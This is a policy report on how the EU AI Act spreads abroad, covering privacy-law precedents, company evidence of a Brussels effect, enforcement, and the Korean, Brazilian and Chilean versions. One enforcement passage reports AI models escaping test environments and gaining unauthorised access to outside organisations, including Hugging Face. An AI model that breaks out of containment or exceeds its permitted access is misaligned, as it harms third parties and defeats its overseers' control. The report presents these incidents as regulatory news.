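- *Trade deals*: the country had a bilateral free trade agreement with the United States in force.
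- *Learning*: its officials attended training backed by the American government, or its students went to American universities.
- *Regional competition*: a neighbour had a high score, which might attract investors.

Income per person served as a rough measure of voluntary imitation, on the reasoning that richer countries have more inventions of their own to protect.

Threats worked at first. Before 2000, being on the watch list was associated with a score 0.38 points higher. After that, the list had no clear effect, and a trade review was associated with a lower score. Morin and Gold connect the change to a 1999 World Trade Organization ruling against unilateral sanctions and to growing resentment of American pressure. Trade deals then took the place of threats. Across the whole period, a bilateral agreement was associated with a score almost 2 points higher. Each training event was associated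 with an increase of 0.012 points, so it took about 80 events to match one point. A country's score was also 0.22 points higher for each extra point scored by its region's leader.

These causes also influenced one another. A trade deal was associated with about 22 more training events, and some countries raised their protection in advance to win a deal, as the Dominican Republic did when it wanted to join talks between the United States and Central America. The model explains 53 percent of the changes within countries, but the shares explained by only one variable add up to about 17 percent. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single reason why a country borrowed a law.

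Scores rose worldwide during these years, and so did the training measure, which counted all events since 1995 and could never fall. The published model has no term for a common worldwide trend, so the estimated size of training's effect may include increases that would have happened anyway.

Morin and Gold measured only what countries enacted and made no claim about interpretation or enforcement. For AI law, a government that adopts a rule to secure a trade deal may have much more reason to pass it than to pay for inspectors afterwards. Berkowitz and colleagues recommended training before adoption so that local lawyers could understand foreign law and adapt it. The American courses in Morin and Gold's study promoted American methods, so they could have made officials familiar with the rules but less inclined to change them.

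### Data protection: how far the law has spread

The nearest large precedent for copying the AI Act is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and puts duties on organisations that use it. The most recent count of data protection laws comes from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports such laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering about 80 percent of the world's people.

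The number of countries with data privacy laws depends on what one counts. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, reached that total in March 2025. Only months earlier, IAPP researchers had counted 144, as reported in Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. The IAPP's count later rose to 179. Greenleaf found an average of 5.4 new countries a year since 2020, far too few to explain that rise, most of which probably reflects a change in what the IAPP counts.

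Not every privacy law follows the GDPR. In May 2023, Greenleaf told Swift (2023), in *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*, that the GDPR had significantly influenced laws in up to 67 countries outside Europe, though the parts they had copied varied widely. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, examined 20 statutes and found that all of them required organisations to register with or notify the authority before using personal data. The GDPR has no such general duty. The EU's 1995 directive did, so some countries may have kept a rule that the EU has since dropped.

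The motives were mixed here too. The EU can issue an *adequacy decision*, which lets personal data flow freely to a country whose protection it considers good enough, and South Korea is among the countries that changed their laws to get one. In Brazil, by contrast, Rafael Zanatta, who directs a privacy think tank there, told Swift that the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data and the arrival of the GDPR gave supporters a brief opportunity in 2018, before a supportive president left office.

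### Authorities, cases and fines

A privacy law needs an authority to apply it, but countries often establish one only after passing the law. In January 2025, the IAPP's *Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* (2025) listed India, Indonesia, Ecuador, Lesotho and several other countries as having a law but no established authority. Indonesia and Ecuador have since introduced agencies, according to Simpson, and India has issued rules to bring its law into force.

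Africa has the clearest recent figures. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a survey by a Kenyan research centre, counted 44 countries with data protection laws in April 2026 and 37 with operational authorities. In the same month, WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reported 45 and 39. On either count, about one in seven African countries with a data protection law has no operational authority.

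An operational authority may still do very little. The Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024) found that most authorities impose fines, but the number of cases they handle varies widely. The census can't cover countries that have no authority. Some African regulators have become active. Kenya's regulator made more than 110 decisions in 2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly update on privacy in Africa* (2026), and Uganda won its first criminal conviction under its data law that July, against a director of a digital lender.

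Raji and colleagues report that African fines are usually below $1 million, with one large exception, the $220 million that Nigeria imposed on Meta in 2024. Nigeria's consumer protection agency issued that fine, partly under consumer law. The country's data protection commission fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000 in 2025. In the Meta case, at least, an older institution with broader powers acted more forcefully than the specialised body created with the new law.

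Greenleaf, in *EU leads US and the rest of the world in enforcement*, observed in 2023 that national regulators in the EU were the only ones that regularly imposed fines of €5 million or more. The law firm CMS (2026) had recorded 2,685 GDPR fines by March 2026, 440 more than a year earlier. Enforcement varies within the EU, however. IT Brew's *Growing number of fines is sign regulators are moving on data privacy* (2024) reported an estimate by the security firm NCC Group that Spain had issued more than 840 privacy fines since 2020 and Ireland only 20, though Ireland's totaled $2.7 billion. Both countries apply the same regulation, and many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. A low number of fines in a country that imported the law is therefore weak evidence that the country has rejected it.

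Fines are also weak evidence of whether organisations obey the law. Greenleaf points out that evidence of compliance requires large social surveys and is very rare, although company data can show some changes in behaviour under the GDPR. None of these counts measures whether people suffer fewer privacy harms.

### From privacy law to AI law

The delay between passing a law and having someone to enforce it will probably recur with AI, and it may be longer. A privacy regulator can decide many complaints by reading documents and questioning the organisation. Checking a high-risk AI system may also require engineers, access to the system and technical standards.

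Many countries also had privacy laws well before the GDPR. Greenleaf counted 76 with national laws in 2011, and many of them had followed earlier European rules. Berkowitz and colleagues would class these countries as already familiar with the law they borrowed. Almost no country had a general AI law before the EU's, so the speed and relative ease with which GDPR-style laws spread may be a misleading guide to how AI laws will spread. The AI Act also offers nothing like the GDPR's adequacy decisions, and a country that copies it gets no automatic access to the European market.

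In both fields, host countries will have to deal with later changes to the law. Greenleaf (2025) concluded for the first time, in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, that revisions of existing privacy laws had become more important than new ones. The European Commission has now proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, so dozens of countries may have to decide whether to update their own versions.

There are still too few AI laws for a statistical study of how well they transplant, but there are enough privacy laws. Researchers could code the at least 67 GDPR-influenced statutes for how much each country adapted the law and how familiar it was with earlier privacy rules, then compare how long each country took to set up an authority and how many cases it decided. They would need to account for national income and trade pressure from the EU, since both could affect how a country copies and enforces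 a law. Such a study would test the transplant effect on a single borrowed statute, which Berkowitz and colleagues could not do with their data.

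## Company data on whether EU rules travel with products

People in a country with no AI law may still benefit from the EU's AI Act if companies build one product to EU requirements and sell it everywhere. Counting statutes won't reveal this, but company data sometimes can, as long as it excludes what the Act already requires of foreign companies.

### Whom Article 2 binds

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act binds providers that sell an AI system or put it into use in the EU, or that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also binds deployers located in the EU, as well as providers and deployers in other countries if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

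Suppose a company in Toronto makes a tool that ranks job applicants. If it sells the tool to an employer in Lyon, the Act binds the company as provider and the employer as deployer. If a Toronto recruitment agency runs the tool and sends a shortlist to Lyon, the Act binds both the agency and the toolmaker because the employer uses the tool's output in the EU, even though nobody sold the tool there. If a Toronto hospital uses the tool to hire nurses for its own wards, the Act does not apply to that use, even if some applicants are French citizens.

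EU legislators applied the AI Act to foreign companies whose AI output is used in the EU, to stop European companies from avoiding the law by sending work abroad. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, but Article 2 refers only to output used there, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a foreign company that never expected its output to reach Europe.

The Act sets further duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that these duties already apply to developers outside the EU who place such a model on the European market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. A dispute over two American developers now centres on this exemption.

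In the Toronto example, a de facto Brussels effect is possible only in the hospital's case. It would occur if the toolmaker gave the hospital the same testing, records and override controls as the employer in Lyon, even though EU law didn't require it to.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford's theory predicts that companies will apply EU rules outside the EU under five conditions. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) lists them as market size, regulatory capacity, stringent standards, inelastic targets and nondivisibility. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* explains that a target is inelastic if regulation does not much change demand for the product. A product is nondivisible if the company can't simply make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

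| Condition | Hiring tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met: employers in 27 countries | Met: developers want European users and business customers |
| Regulatory capacity | Unproven: duties start in December 2027, most standards are unfinished, and national authorities will enforce them | Partly met: the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Strict rules | Met on paper, compared with most countries | Met on paper for the most capable models |
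| Inelastic target | Doubtful: an employer can go back to reading applications by hand | Mostly met: few substitutes escape the same rules |
| Non-divisible | Partly: one set of training data, but separate settings for each customer | Met for training and security, but not for features or release dates |

Divisibility, or how easily a company can sell different versions of a product in different markets, probably matters most here. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that making two versions may require "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining both versions. The maker of a hiring tool can avoid this expense for some duties by training and testing one ranking model and switching the override button and logs on or off for each customer. Human oversight also depends on the employer,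 because the product can't ensure that a Toronto hospital trains its recruiters to question a score.

A leading general-purpose model costs so much to train that few developers would train a second one for a single region. If a developer assesses the model's risks before release and protects it from theft, users everywhere benefit. But it can easily offer a voice assistant in Brazil and withhold it in Germany.

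A government considering copying the Act could use the same distinction. Its citizens may already get the parts that companies can't limit to the EU, for as long as the EU keeps its rules. The government needs its own law, and someone to enforce it, for the parts that companies can switch off outside the EU.

### Forecasts from 2022

In August 2022, when the Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for some high-risk products. High-risk products as a whole made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect most likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal tools and some biometric categorisation. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. None of these forecasts has been fairly tested, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

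Some of their other expectations are easier to check. They thought legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, and they did. They also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation than the EU, and it still has no overarching federal AI law. Their confidence in the EU's regulatory capacity looks less sound after the missed deadlines for standards and the postponement of the high-risk duties.

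One forecast gave a "modest chance" to companies labelling AI-generated content worldwide, reasoning that removing a label outside the EU could look dishonest. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* was more confident, predicting disclosure on most websites and apps worldwide. The EU's transparency duties began in August 2026, so researchers could now compare what the same chatbot tells users in Germany and in Brazil.

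Brookings was more sceptical about the Act as a whole, expecting a clear effect for AI in regulated products and on international platforms but little for localised systems. A later assessment, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found the effect less apparent for AI than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

### Three percent of companies

The largest body of company data comes from a project that the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, runs with UNESCO. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported from the foundation's analysis that 47 percent of the companies citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based". The percentages apply to successively smaller groups:

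| Group | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% of the sample | about 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% of those with a framework | about 205 |
| Cite the Act from outside the EU | 47% of those citing it | about 96 |

About 96 companies outside the EU, or 3 percent of the sample, cite the Act. About 34 of them, or 35 percent, are American.

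The original report, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), counts 2,972 companies and says only that "nearly half" of those citing the Act operate outside the EU. One page puts the share of companies with a framework at 28.7 percent rather than 13 percent, but the report's sector figures are consistent with 13 percent.

The 47 percent figure is also less impressive because most of the sample is outside the EU. The report counts 676 companies in Europe apart from the United Kingdom, including some in non-EU countries such as Switzerland and Norway. If about 109 EU companies cite the Act, then at least 16 percent of the EU companies in the sample cite it, compared with at most about 4 percent of all other companies.

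The companies are also unusually large, because the project favoured firms with a high market value and many employees. It also gave more places to sectors where AI posed greater risks to workers. A language model then read the companies' public documents and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This is a reasonable way to measure what companies disclose, but a firm could apply EU rules without publishing anything about them.

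A company can also cite the Act without complying with it. Only 12.4 percent of the sample reported a policy on human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7 percent reported a formal register of their AI models. Of the 836 companies that reported any AI impact assessment, 71.3 percent disclosed no oversight policy. Most of the Act's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so many of these companies could not have broken them. The low figures still show that citing the Act is weak evidence of a company's daily practice.

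A citation also doesn't prove that a company adopted the rules voluntarily. Hajdari first says that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that it binds foreign firms whose systems are used in the EU. Many of the American firms citing it have a large European business, so Article 2 probably covers at least part of what they do. The foundation's published figures do not separate the systems a company sells in the EU from those it sells only elsewhere.

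### What companies did under the GDPR

Privacy researchers have come closer to measuring what companies do, because websites publish their privacy policies. Google and Facebook announced in 2018 that they would extend their new policies to users everywhere, and many people took this as proof of the Brussels effect.

Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular in the United States and run by companies outside the EU, and he collected the version that American users saw. The other 336 were popular in Germany or Britain and served as a comparison.

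Many American policies changed when the GDPR took effect, but usually by less than the European ones. Between April and July 2018, the average American policy grew by 16.7 percent and the average European one by 59.6 percent. About 37 percent of the American sites added no text. Only 18 percent changed their policies as much as Google and Facebook, which replaced more than three quarters of the text.

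The two groups contained different kinds of websites, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 services that had separate American and European versions. He then read a sample of policies by hand to see who received the new rights. Only a small minority of services gave American users GDPR-level protection. Most of those that revised their policies limited at least some of the new protections to people in the EU.

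A second study, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's *Filling the Void* (2024), seems to contradict this. It found that 75 percent of firms used the same policy on their American and European sites. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis thought the cost of following different standards within one firm could explain this, whereas Frankenreiter doubted that such costs mattered much. But a firm can use one policy for everybody and still include a section that applies only to EU residents, so the share of firms with a common policy may be much higher than the share that gives everyone the same rights.

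Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also found more spillover among firms with a physical presence in the EU, and no support for the idea that fear of sanctions led firms to extend the rules. They suggest that compliance staff carry norms and resources from one office to another. If so, a country might gain more from hosting European firms' offices than from having residents who buy from American firms.

Policies only state what companies promise to do, and measurements of what websites actually do are mixed. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. After the GDPR took effect, websites, including those with non-EU audiences that the law did not bind, reduced their connections to outside technology providers. But Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a later test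 in which researchers visited the same 525 popular sites from several countries. Visits from the EU triggered 50.5 percent fewer tracker connections than visits from elsewhere. The average per site was 4.2 for a visitor from Germany and 11.7 for one from California.

Some protection evidently spread, but companies can also tell where a user is and adjust how much they track. AI companies could do this too, since their services run on the same kind of infrastructure. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model providers still used GDPR terms in their privacy policies, but only Mistral, a French company, referred to the AI Act. This is only weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because the AI Act has had less time than the GDPR to influence company documents and most of its duties are unlikely to appear in a privacy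 policy.

### The code of practice

In July 2025, shortly before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, the EU published a code of practice for their developers. The European Commission says it sets out how providers can demonstrate compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

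Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI "voluntarily aligned" with elements of the code to keep their access to the European market. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have the legal duties behind the code. Meta, for example, must comply with the Act if it places a model on the EU market, and must show by other means that it does. The list of signatories therefore mostly shows how companies chose to meet a legal obligation.

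The code could still have an effect outside Europe, because developers usually assess and secure one model for the whole world. But several signatories had published safety policies before the code existed, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report risk assessments and safety measures. To isolate the EU's influence, a researcher would need to find a practice that a developer adopted because of the code, then check whether the developer also used it for a model sold only outside the EU, and there may be very few such models.

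*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a limit on what the code can do for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't easily monitor these models after release, so the code encourages them to put safeguards and documentation in place beforehand. People get both with the model wherever they download it, although they may remove some of the safeguards.

### Products withheld from the EU

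A company can also respond to strict rules by delaying a product in Europe or keeping it out altogether. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported in April 2025 that Meta had released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Meta's chatbots had reached the EU 18 months after the United States, and Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had arrived nine months late and in only eight member states.

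Companies commonly blame delays in the EU on the AI Act, data protection law or the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law for large platforms), according to Euronews (2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, checked how often delays occurred and looked for their causes in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest EU rate, about 26 percent.

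GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI relied on public sources, so it may have missed reasons that companies did not disclose.

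Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the United Kingdom, although they limited some models to selected users. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

These delays are evidence against a strong Brussels effect, because a company that holds back a model in Europe while selling it in America is treating the two markets differently. This evidence is weaker if the version eventually released in Europe is the same as the American one. Developers have strong commercial reasons to release their models in the EU eventually, but they might never do so in a small market that copied the same rules.

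### Enforcement against American developers

In August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests were its first regulatory move under the Act.

Two incidents had made the matter urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen,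 the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual turnover.

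Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers think the Article 2 exemption for research and testing covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 2 does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system, and an escape does not fit that description well.

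The Commission also has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that 40 people worked on AI safety shortly before the AI Office began overseeing some of the world's richest companies. The Commission's main advantage is the size of the European market, which OpenAI and Anthropic would be reluctant to lose. Another country could copy word for word the rule that lets the Commission demand documents, but a developer with few customers there might prefer to leave.

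## What other countries copied from the EU AI Act

Companies can stop applying EU rules outside Europe at any time, so a government that wants lasting protection for its citizens has to pass its own law. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have general AI laws in force with recognisably European provisions, and Brazil and Chile each have a bill that has passed one chamber. These laws and bills show which parts of the AI Act other legislatures wanted.

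### Five texts beside the original

| | Status | Risk tiers | Bans | Check before use | Highest fine | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force in stages; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Banned, high, limited, minimal | Nine practices | Conformity assessment | €35 million or 7% of turnover | National authorities and the AI Office |
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period on fines | "High-impact", with separate duties for generative and very large systems | None | The company decides whether its system is high-impact | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
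| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | High, medium, low | Its own list of prohibited acts | Conformity assessment | Left to government decree | Ministry of Science and Technology, with state inspectors |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | High, medium, minimal | Several close to the EU's | Audit for a place on an official list of trusted systems | Set in the administrative code | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development |
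| Brazil | Senate vote in December 2024; rapporteur's opinion still outstanding in the Chamber in August 2026 | Excessive, high, other | Several close to the EU's | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | 50 million reais or 2% of turnover | Several regulators under the data protection authority |
| Chile | Through the Chamber of Deputies; in the Senate in early 2026 | Unacceptable, high, limited, no evident risk | Several close to the EU's | The company classifies its own system | About $1.5 million in the government's 2024 bill | Data protection agency |

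Sorting AI systems by risk is the most widely copied part of the Act, and all five texts do it. The bans have spread less evenly. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thought other countries might well copy them because they are among the Act's few concrete rules. Kazakhstan and the two Latin American bills did so, and all three restrict social scoring. Vietnam wrote its own list, which includes acts against national security, and South Korea has no bans.

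Of the five, only Vietnam adopted the conformity assessment. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington thinks the cost deters other governments. It says a start-up must pay auditors and write long technical files before launching anything. The files are a burden, but CEPA exaggerates the auditing, because the EU lets most providers of stand-alone systems do the assessment themselves.

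None of the five laws and bills copied the EU's division of enforcement between national authorities and a central office. The three laws in force rely on ministries that also promote technology or industry, while the two bills would rely on data protection authorities, which don't have that second role. Five cases are too few to show a pattern, but a ministry that must help AI companies grow has a reason to be lenient with them, and South Korea is an example of what can result.

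### What South Korea kept, dropped and added

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The act adopted the European idea of extra duties for AI in sensitive fields. It defines *high-impact AI* as systems used in a listed area that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes hiring, loans, medical devices and public services, much like the EU's. It also covers drinking water and nuclear facilities. In education, it covers student assessment only up to secondary school, whereas the EU's list covers every level.

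South Korea's AI law requires companies that offer high-impact AI to manage its risks, explain its results as far as technology allows, arrange human oversight and keep records. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that this may go further than the EU's rule, because the Korean law apparently applies even if a system isn't on sale in Korea.

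The Assembly dropped the bans and the conformity assessment. Under Article 33, a company must determine for itself whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the ministry for confirmation. CEPA says developers file a risk review with the ministry, but the article doesn't require that. Companies must also "endeavour" to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. They face no penalty if they don't, but they have an incentive to do it because government agencies must give priority to assessed products when buying.

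The EU's highest fixed fine is roughly 2,000 times South Korea's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the South Korean ministry can fine a company for disobeying an order, failing to tell users about AI, or failing to appoint a required representative. A company with no risk management plan would therefore first be ordered to write one, and would be fined only if it disobeyed.

Much of what the Assembly added is support for industry, including data centres, training data and help for start-ups. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that lawmakers describe 80 to 90 percent of the Act as promotion.

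The Act also requires some foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative, who submits their safety reports and deals with the ministry. A company must do so if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
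- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year
- an earlier fine under the Act

The EU places a similar duty on foreign providers of high-risk systems, but regardless of their size. OpenAI has said it will follow the Korean requirement, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site.

South Korea has enacted its rules, but the ministry is generally holding back both investigations and fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration lists exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the privacy association IAPP, quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

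### Why South Korea borrowed from Europe

The EU wanted common rules for a single market of 27 countries. South Korea had no such market to unify, so it must have had other reasons for following the EU's approach. The fullest account is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University. It traces the decision to the Ministry of Science and ICT and to the groups whose support the ministry needed.

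The part of the ministry responsible for AI grew out of a telecommunications regulator. Park argues that it preferred a general law because this gave it authority over AI in every industry, ahead of rival ministries. It also wanted the law passed quickly. Its early drafts included a principle of allowing AI first and regulating later, which civil society groups attacked and the National Human Rights Commission asked the Assembly to delete. The bill lapsed in 2024. The ministry then won enough support for a law that combined the subsidies industry wanted with at least some of the European safeguards activists had demanded.

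Haste also affected the drafting. Members of the new Assembly introduced 19 bills, which a committee merged in November 2024. The merged bill contains two overlapping duties to label AI-generated content, which Park calls a drafting error. When the bill reached the judiciary committee in December, the chairman proposed passing it and fixing any defects later.

Other interests pulled South Korea's law away from the European model. The country has large technology companies of its own, such as Naver, which had about 63 percent of its search traffic in 2025, compared with Google's 30 percent. American companies lobbied too, and the government listened partly because it feared a trade dispute. Organised interests, which Kahn-Freund advised looking at, explain this law better than any general fit between Korean and European society.

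Park advised the ministry against the European model in 2021 and later drafted a proposal that fed into the government's plan to amend the Act. His claim that officials wanted more power for their ministry is therefore one side's account of a dispute, though the ministry partly funded his research. His comparison of the legal texts is easier to check.

### How the ministry changed whom the law protects

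The Korean Act places its duties on "AI business operators", who develop AI or use it to offer products and services. Before the law took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum interpreted these two groups as developers and deployers, as in Europe. Under a guideline the ministry issued in January 2026, however, the second group includes firms that supply AI products to others but not firms that use AI in their own work. Those firms count as "users", whom most of the duties exist to protect.

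Park illustrates the change with a hiring tool:

| Party | EU AI Act | South Korea, on the ministry's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the tool | Provider, with the heaviest duties | Business operator, with duties |
| Start-up that resells it unchanged | Distributor, with light duties | Business operator, with duties |
| Company that hires with it | Deployer, with duties | User, whom the duties protect |
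| Job applicant | Person whom the duties protect | Outside most of the duties |

European law makes the developer and the employer protect the job applicant, while South Korean law makes the developer and the reseller protect the employer. The ministry wanted to avoid burdening the many ordinary businesses that use AI. Park thinks its background in telecommunications also played a part, because regulators in that field are used to protecting customers from a powerful phone company. But an employer or hospital that buys an AI system often has more power than the seller, and can protect itself through the contract.

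The applicant still has some protection. The guideline recommends considering affected people in some cases, the voluntary impact assessment covers everyone's fundamental rights, and Korean privacy law gives people some rights over fully automated decisions. The guideline also does not bind courts, and Park believes the ordinary meaning of the statute supports the European reading.

The ministry also narrowed the high-impact category, which looks broad in the statute, and it is now almost empty in practice. A hiring system counts only if it is fully automated, so an employer can avoid the category by having a person take part in the decision. Officials said few current uses qualify apart from highly automated cars, and the accompanying decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the operators' duties if they comply with transport law.

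Some of these changes are sensible adaptations. The EU itself decided in 2026 to limit duties that duplicate product safety law, and a carmaker gains nothing from filing the same risk plan twice. Changing the protected group is harder to defend, because it comes close to the form of rejection in which a host country keeps a borrowed rule but gives it another purpose. Legrand would expect lawyers in the host country to give the rule their own meaning, but here officials did so partly on purpose, to avoid going back to the Assembly for an amendment.

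### Repairs to the Korean law

The presidential council on AI strategy, which the Act established, has told the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" and to separate the duties of developers, distributors and deployers. The first amendment to the Act made neither change. It mainly dealt with a research institute, public purchasing and access to AI for vulnerable groups, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

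Members of the Assembly then introduced nine more bills in the six weeks to 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Two would bring the Korean text closer to the EU's. One would require developers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content and service companies to add visible labels, much as the EU divides these duties between providers and deployers. The other would classify AI that assigns tasks to workers or manages them as high-impact, and the EU already lists such systems as high-risk. Other bills depart from the EU's approach, for example by requiring companies to set limits on what an AI agent may do.

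On 6 November, the council decided to amend the Basic Act and existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later, a lawyer at a Seoul conference was still criticising the Act for leaving unclear who must do what (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The lawyer also said there was no adequate procedure for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

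South Korea simplified the European text by merging roles that the EU AI Act keeps separate, and has spent much of the time since trying to separate them again. Park advises other countries that want a lighter version of the Act to keep the roles distinct and get flexibility from technical standards instead. This seems right, since a regulator can update a standard more easily than it can resolve a dispute over whom a law protects.

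### Brazil and Chile: adaptations still in parliament

Brazil's bill adapts the EU AI Act in the opposite direction from South Korea's law. Marco Almada describes the bill in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* as an attempt to strengthen the Act's protection of fundamental rights. People affected by high-risk systems could ask for an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it. The Senate's text would also make AI developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which the Act does not require.

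The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and 20 months later the Chamber of Deputies was still waiting for its rapporteur's opinion. CEPA reports that industry had weakened some of the high-risk rules before the bill reached the Chamber. For example, the Senate had removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list.

The delay leaves Brazilians without the bill's protections, but it lets deputies take account of the EU's postponement and South Korea's confusion over roles, which the senators could not do. The dispute with industry may still influence the deputies more than foreign experience does.

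Chile's bill follows the EU's four risk levels more closely but relies on companies to classify their own systems. According to Park, the Senate was reviewing it in early 2026. So far, each bill is evidence only of what one chamber was willing to pass.

### Borrowing from California and Canada

South Korea borrowed from two North American bills as well as from the EU AI Act. Its safety duties for very large AI systems draw partly on SB 1047, a Californian bill for the developers of the most advanced models. California's governor vetoed that bill in 2024, before the Korean Assembly voted on its own law. The term "high-impact" came from a Canadian bill, which lapsed 11 days after the Korean vote. Neither bill ever took effect, so South Korea could not study how they worked in practice.

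The Californian rule may still have been easy to accept because, when Park wrote, no Korean model had used enough computing power to be covered by it, so the cost of complying would fall on foreign developers. The ministry drew its more detailed guidance on risk management from both the EU's Act and a voluntary American framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

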